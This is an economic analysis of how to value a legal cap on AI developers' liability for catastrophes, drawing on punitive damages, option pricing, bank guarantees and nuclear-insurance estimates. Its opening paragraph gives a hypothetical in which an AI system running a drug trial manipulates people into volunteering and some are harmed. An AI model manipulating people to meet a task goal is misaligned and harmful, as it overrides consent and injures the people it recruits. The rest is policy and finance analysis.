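Weil proposes charging developers for these risks before the worst happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. They could sue for their injuries. If the episode showed that the developer had also risked something far worse, Weil would have the court add punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, to reflect the disaster that could have happened. The court would add more if preventing the smaller harm would have done more to reduce the larger risk.

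The proposal works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only 10 times that loss if there are 10. On AXRP he put the current limit of insurance at around $10 billion, although his paper used $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more cover. With 1,000 near misses and a limit of $10 billion, punitive damages could cover harms of up to $10 trillion, enough for the million deaths in his example but far short of extinction.

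A $10 billion cap that included punitive damages would stop courts from awarding more than that, even against a developer with $200 billion. Weil opposes applying the nuclear model to AI for a related reason. He thinks capping liability makes sense only if its main purpose is to compensate victims, and he wants liability to make developers more careful.

Trout raises four objections to the proposal. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, which might violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause and would require a major change across all of tort law. Smaller harms that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate how such harms relate to catastrophic risk case by case, with erratic results. And developers would receive such a noisy signal that they might consider it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Trout would instead charge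 developers a fee in advance.

Weil responds to the complaint about erratic awards on AXRP by saying that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they are not systematically biased, because developers respond to the payment they expect on average. That is reasonable if developers can predict the average, but it doesn't address cases where there are no near misses. His plan also faces a substantial legal obstacle, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness and he needs courts to award them without either. A valuation of a cap under existing law should therefore leave out his extra damages. If legislators adopted his plan first and a cap afterwards, the cap could be worth many times more, because the developer would have had much more to pay without it.

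### How a cap could change the odds

All these figures hold the developer's behaviour fixed. But a developer with less to lose may spend less on safety, which would make a disaster more likely.

Suppose it spends x dollars a year on care, and that the yearly chance of a disaster is

p = p0·exp(−kx),

where p0 is the chance if it takes no care and k measures how effective the spending is. If it would have to pay M after a disaster, its total expected cost is x + Mp. An extra dollar of care reduces the expected payment by kMp dollars, so the developer keeps spending until kMp = 1. At that point

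p = 1/(kM).

Halving M doubles the chance of disaster, and cutting M from $200 billion to $10 billion raises it twentyfold.

In the running example, suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 without a cap. Then 1/k is $200 million, so each extra $200 million of yearly care cuts the chance by about 63%. With the cap, the chance rises to 1 in 50. The developer's expected payment is $200 million a year in both cases, from a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $200 billion without the cap or a 1-in-50 chance of paying $10 billion with it. The developer gains the $599 million a year it no longer spends on care, about three times the $190 million calculated at the old odds. The uncompensated harm to everyone else rises from $800 million a year to $19.8 billion. A valuation that uses the old odds can therefore be too low, especially if it is meant to measure the cap's cost to other people.

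The result depends heavily on what else the developer stands to lose. Trout criticises the standard account of judgment-proof firms for assuming that they care only about their current assets and not their future profits. Suppose a disaster would also destroy $100 billion of business value that courts could not collect, such as expected profits from customers who would leave. The developer then has $300 billion at stake without the cap and $110 billion with it, so the cap raises the chance of disaster by a factor of about 2.7. The table sets the chance without the cap at 1 in 1,000 whether or not this extra loss is included, which requires a different k for each case.

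| Business value lost whatever the cap | Chance of disaster with the cap | Fall in yearly spending on care | Expected harm per year with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50 | $599 million | $20 billion |
| $100 billion | About 1 in 370 | $301 million | $2.7 billion |

These numbers illustrate a method and are not evidence about any real company. Nobody has measured k for an AI developer, and the formula assumes that more spending always helps and that the developer weighs its costs exactly. The chance of disaster also cannot rise above p0, its level when the developer takes no care. If p0 is 1 in 200, the cap could raise the chance at most fivefold.

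Real developers may not respond so strongly to liability. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident, because he thinks the race for market share matters more. His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that raising a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less of the risky activity without making them more careful. The formula instead implies that developers would keep taking more care as the cap rose, and that a developer liable for the full $1 trillion would cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 5,000.

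Doubt about the law would also weaken the effect of a cap. If the developer has only a 30% chance of losing in court, the cap reduces its average payment after a disaster from $60 billion to $3 billion. The developer also loses $100 billion of business value whatever the court decides, so its total stake falls from $160 billion to $103 billion, and the chance of disaster rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

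## Can standard option-pricing formulas value the cap?

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promises to repay a failed bank's depositors, up to a limit. The San Francisco Fed's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) explains this promise as a put option. When a bank's assets fall below its deposits, the bank fails and in effect sells its assets to the FDIC for the value of the deposits. Merton's *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (1977) showed that the formula for pricing share options can therefore price such a guarantee.

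The formula can value a bank guarantee without an estimate of how often banks fail, but only if someone could copy the guarantee's payments by trading. Nobody can do that for a liability cap, so the formula does not solve the problem of the missing odds of an AI disaster.

### Merton's formula

Suppose a firm owes D, due in T years, and the government promises to pay whatever the firm cannot. If the firm's assets are worth V today, the guarantee is worth

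G = D·exp(−iT)·N(−d2) − V·N(−d1),

where

d1 = [ln(V/D) + (i + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d2 = d1 − σ√T.

Here i is the yearly interest rate on a safe loan, and exp(−iT) converts a payment due in T years into today's money. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the assets' yearly returns. At a volatility of 10%, returns fall within 10 percentage points of their average in about two years out of three. N(x) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below x. The first term is the average debt the government will have to pay off, and the second is the average value of the assets it will take over in return. The formula calculates both averages as if the assets grew at the safe interest rate.

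Take assets of 100, a guaranteed debt of 90, one year and zero interest.

| Volatility (σ) | d1 | d2 | N(−d1) | N(−d2) | Value of the guarantee (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.104 | 1.004 | 0.135 | 0.158 | About 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.627 | 0.427 | 0.265 | 0.335 | About 3.6 |

Doubling the volatility from 10% to 20% makes the guarantee about five times as valuable. The government pays only if the assets lose more than a tenth of their value, which is a fall of about one standard deviation at 10% volatility but only about half of one at 20%.

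### Why the formula needs no forecast

The formula doesn't include the return that investors expect on the assets. A simpler example shows why. Suppose the assets, worth 100 today, will be worth either 120 or 80 in a year, and interest is again zero. A guarantee of 90 of debt will pay nothing in the first case and 10 in the second.

A trader can produce the same payments as the guarantee with 5 of her own money. She borrows a quarter of the assets, sells them for 25 and holds the total of 30 in cash. In a year, she must buy that quarter back to return it. This costs 30 if the assets have risen to 120, leaving her with nothing, and 20 if they have fallen to 80, leaving her with 10. The guarantee must therefore also be worth 5, because at any other price someone could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the other.

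An investor who puts the chance of a fall at 20% expects the guarantee to pay 2 on average, while one who puts it at 50% expects 5. Both should accept a price of 5, because the trader's method works regardless of the odds. Merton (1977), in *On the Pricing of Contingent Claims and the Modigliani-Miller Theorem*, explains that the price of the underlying asset already reflects expected returns and the price of risk.

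Real prices move in many small steps, so the trader would have to keep adjusting her position. In his Nobel lecture, reprinted in *The Derivatives Sourcebook* (2025), Merton sets out the conditions under which these adjustments copy the payments exactly. Traders must be able to trade continuously at no cost, and the asset's price must move without jumps. Investors must agree on the asset's volatility but need not agree on its expected return.

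Economists have applied the method well beyond traded shares. Miller could not observe the value or volatility of each company's total assets, so he worked out both from the price and volatility of its shares. Ritchken, Thomson and Popova (1995), in *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees*, modelled a bank's assets as loans to risky firms, which turns deposit insurance into an option on other options. Acker and Jacewitz, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, priced a guarantee for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. The issuers had no traded shares, so Acker and Jacewitz used the market prices of the coins. Their estimates ranged from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents a year per dollar insured. The shares Miller used and the stablecoins both traded every day, at prices that reflected the assets behind the guarantee.

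### Putting an AI developer into the formula

In the running example, the cap has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of saving the developer $190 billion, so the expected saving is $190 million a year. The cap is a put on the developer's net worth with a strike of $190 billion, so an analyst might set V at $200 billion, D at $190 billion and the volatility at 20%. With those inputs, the formula gives a value of $11 billion for one year of the cap. At 10% volatility, it gives $3.8 billion.

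These figures are far too high because they include protection that the cap does not provide. A debt guarantee pays if the firm's assets lose value for any reason, but the cap does nothing for a developer that loses its customers to a better model. Treating the cap as a call on the loss would instead give a value of zero, because the loss is zero today and in Merton's model an asset whose value reaches zero stays there. Neither the $11 billion figure nor the zero depends on the probability of a disaster.

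The loss from a disaster would also arrive as a jump. Suppose the assets in the simple example had a third possible value of 20, at which the guarantee would pay 70. The trader would spend 5 of her 30 in cash on buying back the assets and have 25 left, which is 45 less than the guarantee would pay. No mix of cash and assets matches all three payments.

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, proved that continuous trading does not protect an option seller against price jumps. A seller who hedges in the standard way will seem to earn more than they should in quiet periods, then suffer a large loss when the price jumps. He added that using a higher volatility figure in the formula could not have protected the seller, whatever finite figure they chose.

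McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, argued that Merton's formula would greatly understate the value of deposit insurance, because large, sudden price changes are much more common than the bell curve implies. Even an examiner who watched a bank continuously could not close it in time if a single price jump wiped out its capital.

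An analyst also cannot learn the size or frequency of such jumps from calm years. A decade of share prices has a 99% chance of containing no disaster if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, and still a 90% chance if the risk is 1 in 100. Share prices could show the same volatility in both cases, although the cap is worth ten times as much in the second.

Merton's lecture in *The Derivatives Sourcebook* defends using the formula for some assets that nobody trades. A bank could build a portfolio of traded assets that tracks the untraded one as closely as possible. The remaining error would be unrelated to the price of any traded asset, so investors with diversified holdings should not charge for bearing it, and the formula would still hold. This argument is reasonable for a private company that resembles listed ones, but no portfolio tracks the losses from an AI disaster before it happens. The bank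 would be left holding cash, and the value of the cap would be someone's forecast of its average payment.

Merton's defence also assumes that prices do not jump and that the remaining error is not a risk that investors in general want to avoid. Naik and Lee, in *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns*, studied jumps that affect the whole market. With such jumps, trading the underlying asset and a safe bond cannot determine the option's price, so they had to derive it from a model of the economy.

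Finally, a cap saves the developer nothing until a court would have made it pay. At an interest rate of 4%, a ten-year wait for the award reduces the present value of the saving by about a third. The disaster might also destroy much of what the developer owns. If the assets available for claims fell from $200 billion to $60 billion, the cap would save the developer $50 billion instead of $190 billion.

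### What is left of the formula

Without a way to copy the payments, the value of one year of the cap, ignoring interest, is

p × S × m,

where p is the chance of a disaster that year and S is the developer's average saving if one happens. The price of risk, m, is what investors would pay for each dollar of expected saving. In the two-outcome example, the investor who saw a 20% chance of a fall expected the guarantee to pay 2, but its price was 5, so m was 2.5 by that investor's odds. The market price of the assets provided that figure. No market provides it for AI disasters.

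Setting m to 1 gives the expected cost of a guarantee, while its fair value uses the m at which investors would willingly take on the risk. The difference can determine whether a government programme seems to make or lose money. Under a 1990 law, the US budget records the expected cost of federal loans and loan guarantees, discounted at the government's own borrowing rate. Lucas reports in *Valuation of Government Policies and Projects* that new federal credit in 2010 appeared to save the government about $14 billion on this basis, but cost about $32 billion once she charged for market risk. Market risk matters here because borrowers default most often in recessions, when taxpayers find the losses hardest to bear.

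The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, found a similar gap in *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*. For a range of moderately risky projects, assuming lenders would recover 55% of the debt after a default, the budget cost was 1% to 6% of the amount lent, while the fair value was 9% to 21%. CBO took its default rates from credit ratings because the nuclear industry's own record was too short, but there are no comparable ratings for AI disasters. CBO's estimates are also not a guide to the value of a cap on accident liability, because the risk of a nuclear accident hardly affected them. An accident is unlikely, and the government would owe no more than the debt.

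Some economists reject the extra charge for risk. Lucas describes an influential 1970 argument by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind that a government can ignore the risk of its projects because it holds so many of them and spreads the results across all taxpayers. They assumed that the results were unrelated to the state of the economy, and Agnar Sandmo later pointed out that their disagreement with other economists depended on that assumption. Lucas thinks the assumption doesn't hold for most government credit. She adds that market prices may even understate the social cost when the government takes on rare losses that tend to coincide with market crashes.

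### Would an AI disaster come in bad times?

A recession can cause loan defaults, but an AI disaster can happen without one. A flaw in a widely used model could do as much damage in a boom as in a recession, and so could an earthquake. Investors buy catastrophe bonds that carry earthquake risk partly because that risk has little to do with the business cycle. AI disasters might even be more likely in booms, when developers release new systems fastest. These are reasons to expect a low price of risk.

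However, a large enough disaster would create its own bad times. Economists often write

m = (1 − f)^(−g),

where f is the fraction by which people's consumption falls below its normal level and g measures how much they dislike risk. A $1 trillion loss is about 3% of a year's US output. The fall in consumption could be much larger if the disaster also caused a stock market crash or forced businesses to switch off AI systems they relied on. The table applies the formula to the expected saving of $190 million a year.

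| Fall in consumption (f) | Value of the cap per year if g = 4 | Value of the cap per year if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $215 million | $258 million |
| 10% | $290 million | $545 million |
| 30% | $791 million | $6.7 billion |

The price of risk has little effect on the cap's value if the economy can easily absorb the loss, but it can matter as much as the probability of the disaster if people are very risk-averse and the disaster causes a depression.

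The value of m could also be below 1, because AI systems capable of causing $1 trillion of harm might exist mainly in futures where AI has also made people much richer. If consumption is 20% above its expected level and then falls by 3%, m is about 0.54 with g at 4, and the cap is worth about $103 million a year. This argument is weaker if the gains from AI go to a few people and the damage falls on others.

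Under a bare cap, the victims bear the loss, and they would be badly off that year even if the economy did well. A dollar of compensation is worth more to a family that has lost its home than a 3% fall in average consumption would suggest. A bare cap could therefore harm victims more than it benefits the developer's shareholders, even though the shareholders gain the same number of dollars that the victims lose.

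### How economists valued the guarantee of large banks

Before and during the 2008 financial crisis, many investors expected governments to rescue large banks, although few governments had promised to. In the Bank of England paper *The implicit subsidy of banks*, Noss and Sowerbutts (2012) estimated what this expectation was worth to major British banks in 2010.

| Method | Evidence | Subsidy in 2010 |
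|---|---|---|
| Funding advantage | How much more banks would pay to borrow if lenders expected no rescue | About £40 billion |
| Option model using past prices | Past movements in bank shares | About £30 billion |
| Option model using option prices | The prices of options on bank shares | About £120 billion |

Agencies give many banks two credit ratings, one of which assumes no government help. The funding-advantage estimate multiplied the difference in borrowing costs between the two ratings by the debt that a rescue would protect. The option models instead estimate what the government would have to pay to restore the banks' capital after a large fall in their assets.

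Noss and Sowerbutts warn that the £120 billion may be too high because frightened investors pay more than the expected loss for protection against a crash. Lucas would count that extra payment as part of the cost. The £30 billion is closer to an expected cost and the £120 billion to a fair value, although the two models also differ in how they estimate extreme losses.

The consultancy Oxera had used an option model to put the subsidy at only £5.9 billion. Noss and Sowerbutts changed its assumptions in turn:

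| Assumptions | Standard model | Model with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% interest rate, rescue only at the end of the year | £5.9 billion | £8.7 billion |
| 1.2% interest rate, rescue only at the end of the year | £41 billion | £59 billion |
| 1.2% interest rate, rescue at any time in the year | £90 billion | £123 billion |

The largest estimate is about 20 times the smallest, and the interest rate accounts for much of the difference. In these models, the interest rate also sets the expected growth of the banks' assets. A fall of only 1.5% in total assets triggered a rescue, so slightly slower growth made a rescue much more likely. Including jumps in asset values raised each estimate by less than half. Jumps would matter far more for an AI cap, because ordinary changes in a developer's business never trigger it.

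Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, found evidence of a government guarantee in US option prices. An investor could insure against a crash in bank shares by buying a put on an index of the financial sector, or a separate put on each company in it. The separate puts cost more because they also pay when a single bank fails. From 2003 to 2007, the extra cost never exceeded 3.3 cents per dollar insured, but in March 2009 it reached 12.4 cents. The extra cost should have shrunk, since bank shares were increasingly rising and falling together. The likely explanation is that investors expected the government to rescue the sector but not necessarily every bank.

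Changes in the gap after government announcements support this explanation. The gap widened by 31% on average in the five days after news that made a rescue more likely, and narrowed by 38% after news that made one less likely. No similar gap appeared when technology shares crashed between 2000 and 2002.

Kelly and colleagues valued the guarantee by modelling it as a cap on the losses of the sector's shareholders. They estimated that the guarantee made crash insurance 73% cheaper during the crisis and was worth $282 billion to shareholders on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Too-Systemic-To-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2011), attributed as much as half of the sector's value during the crisis to the guarantee. The option prices are good evidence that investors expected a rescue, but the dollar figures depend heavily on the model.

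### What AI developers' share prices and filings could show

Options on an AI developer's shares could at least put an upper limit on the odds of a disaster. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the shares lose 90% of their value within a year costs 2 cents. If a disaster would certainly cause such a fall, then p × m cannot be more than about 2%. The real figure could be far lower, because the shares could also collapse after a failed product or a funding crisis. The limit fails if investors expect a rescue. Kelly and colleagues warn that an expected rescue can make crash insurance cheaper just as the danger is rising.

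The reaction of share prices to a new law could be more informative. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of events in 1984, when a US regulator named certain banks as too big to fail. Shareholders in the named banks gained, while shareholders in the banks it didn't name lost.

Suppose Congress unexpectedly passed a cap for a developer with a market value of $300 billion, and investors expected the law to last 20 years. At a 5% discount rate, a subsidy of $190 million a year would be worth $2.4 billion, or 0.8% of the company's value, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price movement. A subsidy of $5 billion a year would be worth $62 billion, or 21% of its value, which the test could detect. The test would work less well if investors had expected the law, or if the same bill changed other rules. For a company such as Google, which has many other businesses, even a large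 subsidy might be hard to detect.

Securities filings are more useful for estimating how much a developer could pay than how likely it is to have to pay. They report a company's cash, other assets and debts, which help to establish A. They also describe legal risks, but usually without probabilities. US accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit only once the loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount, so a developer's balance sheet could show no liability for a catastrophe until after one had happened.

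## What happened when economists valued the nuclear liability cap?

Economists cannot use market prices to value a cap on AI liability, but nuclear power has had a similar cap since 1957, and it has insurance premiums and engineering studies that AI lacks. Economists who used that evidence valued the American cap at between about $3,000 and $22 million per reactor per year, and a German study of full nuclear insurance produced figures above €1 billion. Mistakes and differences in method explain more of this range than disagreement about reactor safety does.

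### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators pay for accidents in two layers and caps what they owe. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site currently buys $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor, which raises up to another $15 billion. If claims may exceed both layers, each owner pays a further 5%, which brings the limit to about $16.3 billion.

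Operators owe nothing above the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and that the act names no source for the money. For large reactors, the act therefore combines an industry pool with a liability cap, and doesn't guarantee compensation above the cap. The pool would pay slowly, because owners contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, argues that the delay makes the pool worth less than its stated size.

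Under other parts of the act, the federal government does pay for damage. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for any further damage up to $560 million. The government also covers the entire liability of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion, although it can fine them for breaking safety rules.

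No accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. The costliest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

### Extrapolating from insurance premiums

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the price of insurance below the cap to estimate what insurance above it would cost. Horst's (2006) doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, reworked their estimate and lists its inputs. In 1984, operators paid an average of $400,000 a year for $160 million of cover. Dubin and Rothwell subtracted 30% for the insurers' costs and profit, which left an expected loss of $280,000 a year. For the largest accidents, they used a 1985 NRC estimate that the worst case would cause $10 billion of property damage and had an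 8 in 10 million chance of happening per reactor per year.

They then fitted a curve to these two facts. It gives the chance that losses in a year exceed L million dollars as

1 / (1 + exp(a + b·ln L)),

where a and b are numbers chosen to match the premium and the NRC estimate. For large losses, the chance falls roughly in proportion to L^(−b), so b acts as the tail index. The expected loss above the cap then follows from the curve. Dubin and Rothwell put it at $60 million per reactor per year under the original cap of $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

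Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit: Comment*, pointed out that these figures rested on a misreading of the insurance contract. Insurers paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed they paid only for accidents with total damage below $160 million. Part of the premium therefore covered catastrophes, so the premium implied a lower probability of catastrophe than Dubin and Rothwell had calculated. Two years later, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes gave the corrected subsidies as $13.3 million under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one.

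Even the corrected figures are far too high given the inputs. Both calculations counted damage only up to $10 billion, so a $7 billion cap could save operators at most $3 billion per accident. An average saving of $22 million a year would require an accident above the cap at least once every 140 years at each reactor. At that rate, the United States, with roughly 100 reactors, would have had about 25 such accidents since 1990, but it has had none. A saving of $2.3 million a year would still have required about three.

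Horst found the cause, a factor missing from the formula in both papers. Averaging the losses requires the probability attached to each extra million dollars of damage, but both papers used the probability attached to each step in the logarithm of the damage. One such step covers far more dollars at $10 billion than at $10 million. The correct formula multiplies by b/L. With b at 1.24 and L at 10,000, omitting that factor makes the probability density about 8,000 times too large.

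With the factor restored, Horst calculated a subsidy of about $33,000 per reactor per year under the old cap and $3,000 under the new one, in 1985 dollars. The second figure matches a simple multiplication, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing $3 billion has an expected cost of $3,000. A document from BFE, the Swiss energy office, quotes a study that favored such yes-or-no models for nuclear insurance, on the grounds that elaborate loss curves add only false precision.

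The $3,000 figure is calculated correctly but is probably a poor estimate of the subsidy. The $10 billion worst case left out deaths and injuries. The corrected curve also implies a 7% yearly chance of at least $1 million of damage outside each plant, which would mean about seven such accidents a year nationwide. When Horst raised the worst case to $500 billion, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and modelled the insurers' charges in more detail, his estimate of the subsidy rose to between $1 million and $3.4 million.

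Federal agencies also produced estimates. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the General Accounting Office extrapolated from premiums in 1975 and got $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Grist attributes a figure of roughly $30 million to the US government's energy statisticians, but doesn't show how they derived it.

### What insurers know

In the magazine Regulation (2002), four years before Horst published the correction, Anthony Heyes called both sets of estimates, including his own, unreliable at best. He didn't think his estimate was any closer to the truth than the one it corrected. Extrapolating from a premium makes sense if someone at the insurance company knows the odds and has set the price accordingly, but Heyes said nobody there does. Economists can often infer what one party knows from the prices it accepts, but he described nuclear insurance as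 a case of "symmetric ignorance", in which neither side knows the odds.

A premium would be weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe even if insurers were well informed. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover. At that price, insurers would lose money on average if the chance of paying out in full were above 1 in 450 a year. A disaster costing $500 billion must be at least that rare, but the premium is consistent with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 million. The premium has also changed little, from 0.25% of the cover in 1984 to 0.22% in 2025.

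### The Canadian estimates and the court case

Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied the method to Canada, where the law capped an operator's liability at C$75 million. They started from a premium of C$125,000 a year at the Darlington plant in Ontario and tried ten combinations of probability and damage for the worst-case accident. The resulting subsidies ranged from C$670,000 to C$208 million per reactor per year. Like the American figures, these are probably too high because the printed formula lacks the b/L factor. For example, they calculated a subsidy of C$14.7 million for a one-in-a-million chance of a C$10 billion accident, which adds only C$10,000 a year to the expected loss.

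Heyes's figures per kilowatt-hour do not follow from his American result of $2.3 million per reactor per year. He wrote in *Regulation* that his work with Liston-Heyes suggested a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but $2.3 million comes to 0.03 cents if a reactor generates 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Heyes doesn't say where he got the higher figure, though it resembles the most pessimistic Canadian results of 2.8 to 3.6 Canadian cents for a C$100 billion accident. His own guess of 0.5 to 30 cents would be worth $35 million to $2.1 billion per reactor per year.

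In the mid-1990s, the City of Toronto and other plaintiffs unsuccessfully challenged the Canadian cap in court. The economist Ralph Winter was asked how large the subsidy was. He had no Canadian estimate, so in his evidence he cited Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million, a figure that implied an American catastrophe every year or two. He had better evidence on safety. An internal memo indicated that the utility, Ontario Hydro, had some discretion over safety spending even under regulation, and looked for cheaper alternatives. Winter concluded that the cap made accidents more likely, but said nobody could put a precise number on the effect.

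### Using engineering studies instead

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 study of nuclear power, estimated the cap's subsidy from the odds and damages of accidents rather than from premiums. Its analysts took the odds of deadly accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from a Department of Energy model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia. They valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. They concluded that an accident causing about $500 billion of damage would happen 3 times in 100 million years, and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year.

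Those odds and that damage give an expected loss of only $15,000 a year, one-fortieth of the published figure. The source of the remaining $585,000 is unclear. Multiplying $15,000 by a 40-year plant life would produce exactly $600,000, and the same chapter uses 40 years when it discusses the cost of dismantling plants, but the Congressional Budget Office does not say that it multiplied by plant life. Other accidents could also account for the difference, though one with a one-in-a-million chance would have to cause $585 billion of damage.

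The study's main conclusion, that the cap has little effect on the cost of nuclear electricity, holds despite the uncertainty. The study's analysts calculated that even $6 million a year would raise the cost of a new plant's power by only 1%.

### Saving up for the worst case

Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011) reached a very different result for Germany in *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*. They estimated that a nuclear disaster would require an average of €6,090 billion, and found that insuring this sum would add between €0.14 and €67 to the price of each kilowatt-hour. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the study from an insurance research firm in Leipzig.

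The range does not include an estimate of how often disasters happen. pv magazine's *True cost of nuclear examined in new study* (2011) reports that Günther and colleagues thought this probability could scarcely be estimated. They instead calculated how much an operator would have to save each year to accumulate the full sum. Saving €19.5 billion a year at 2% interest produces €6,090 billion after 100 years, which matches their figure. Reaching that sum in ten years would take about €556 billion a year, 28.5 times as much.

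The rest of the range seems to come from the number of funds. Germany had 17 reactors, which together generated about 140 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Building up one shared fund over 100 years costs €0.14 per kilowatt-hour, while building up a separate fund for each reactor costs €2.36. Over ten years, the costs are €3.96 and €67.

A savings fund of this kind differs from an insurance premium because the €6,090 billion would still be there if no disaster happened in 100 years. An insurer collecting €19.5 billion a year for each reactor would break even only if each reactor had such a disaster about once every 312 years. If the odds were one in a million a year, the expected loss would be about €6 million a year. The study also lists premiums of €0.01 to €305.83 a year, depending on the odds, but a unit must be missing, because €305.83 a year would cover the loss only if it happened once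 in 20 billion years.

The result also does not measure the value of a legal cap. Germany had none, and even E.ON's equity was less than 1% of the assumed damage. The study comes closer to estimating the cost of guaranteeing every victim full compensation.

A study for the other side of the energy debate estimated premiums close to zero. Hato Schmeiser, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, estimated premiums for new Swiss reactors for economiesuisse, the country's main business federation. The federation's *Studie zeigt erstmals in Zahlen* (2026) reports his result as 0.000009 to 0.00009 Swiss centimes per kilowatt-hour, even under what it calls very extreme assumptions. Reactors supplying 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year would together pay between CHF 2,700 and CHF 27,000 a year. If every accident cost CHF 100 billion, those premiums would cover one accident across the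 whole fleet every 4 million to 37 million years. The federation relies on expert estimates that new designs are about ten times less likely to have a severe accident than existing Swiss plants with their safety upgrades.

### Paying investors to bear the risk

Most of these estimates are expected losses, with at most a modest addition for insurers' costs. *The external costs of nucleair power*, by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, puts the uninsured risk of a nuclear plant at several million euros a year on that basis. It says that allowing for people's aversion to risk could make the figure dozens of times higher, but that very little is known about how large the allowance should be.

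The Swiss government has had to choose a number, because it sells nuclear cover for some risks that private insurers exclude, such as war. Prime Re Solutions' *Neue Bemessungsgrundlage für die Bundesprämie gemäss Kernenergiehaftpflichtgesetzgebung mit expertenbasierten EVT-Modell* (2025) proposes a premium equal to the expected loss plus 25% of the standard deviation of yearly losses. If a policy pays a fixed amount K with a small chance p, the premium is approximately

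pK + 0.25·K·√p.

For CHF 1.2 billion of cover with a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying out in full, the expected loss is CHF 12,000. Prime Re adds 25% of the loss's standard deviation, which brings the premium to about CHF 960,000, or 80 times the expected loss. It argues that charging only the expected loss would leave taxpayers to carry the rest of the risk for nothing. The 25% is a judgment, and the firm has seen insurers use anything from 10% to 100%.

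Under this formula, disagreement about the odds has less effect on the premium. The second term dominates when disasters are rare, and it depends on the square root of p. Two experts whose odds differ by a factor of 10,000 would set premiums that differ by a factor of about 100.

### The estimates on one scale

The table is based on each reactor generating 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, except for the Canadian figures per kilowatt-hour, which are as published. Amounts are in each source's original currency and are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would roughly triple the oldest amounts, which is a small change compared with the other differences in the table.

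| Estimate | Per reactor per year | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1975 | $317,000 to $403,000 | About 0.005 |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $22 million | 0.3 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, United States | $2.3 million | 0.03 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, Canada | C$670,000 to C$208 million | 0.01 to 3.6 |
| Horst, $10 billion worst case | $3,000 | 0.00004 |
| Horst, $500 billion worst case | $1 million to $3.4 million | 0.01 to 0.05 |
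| Congressional Budget Office, as published | $600,000 | 0.009 |
| Congressional Budget Office, from its stated accident | $15,000 | 0.0002 |
| CE Delft, without risk aversion | Several million euros | Roughly 0.1 |
| Günther and colleagues | €1 billion to €470 billion | 14 to 6,700 |
| economiesuisse, new reactors | CHF 630 to CHF 6,300 | 0.000009 to 0.00009 |

Comparing pairs of calculations that differ mainly in one respect shows where the gaps come from.

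| Reason for the gap | Comparison | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misread contract | Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million and the corrected $2.3 million | About 10 times |
| Error in the formula | The $2.3 million and Horst's $3,000 | About 800 times |
| Severity | Horst's results for worst cases of $10 billion and $500 billion | About 300 to 1,100 times |
| Probability | Odds of a $500 billion accident used by Horst and by the Congressional Budget Office | About 27 times |
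| Unexplained | The Congressional Budget Office's $600,000 and $15,000 | 40 times |
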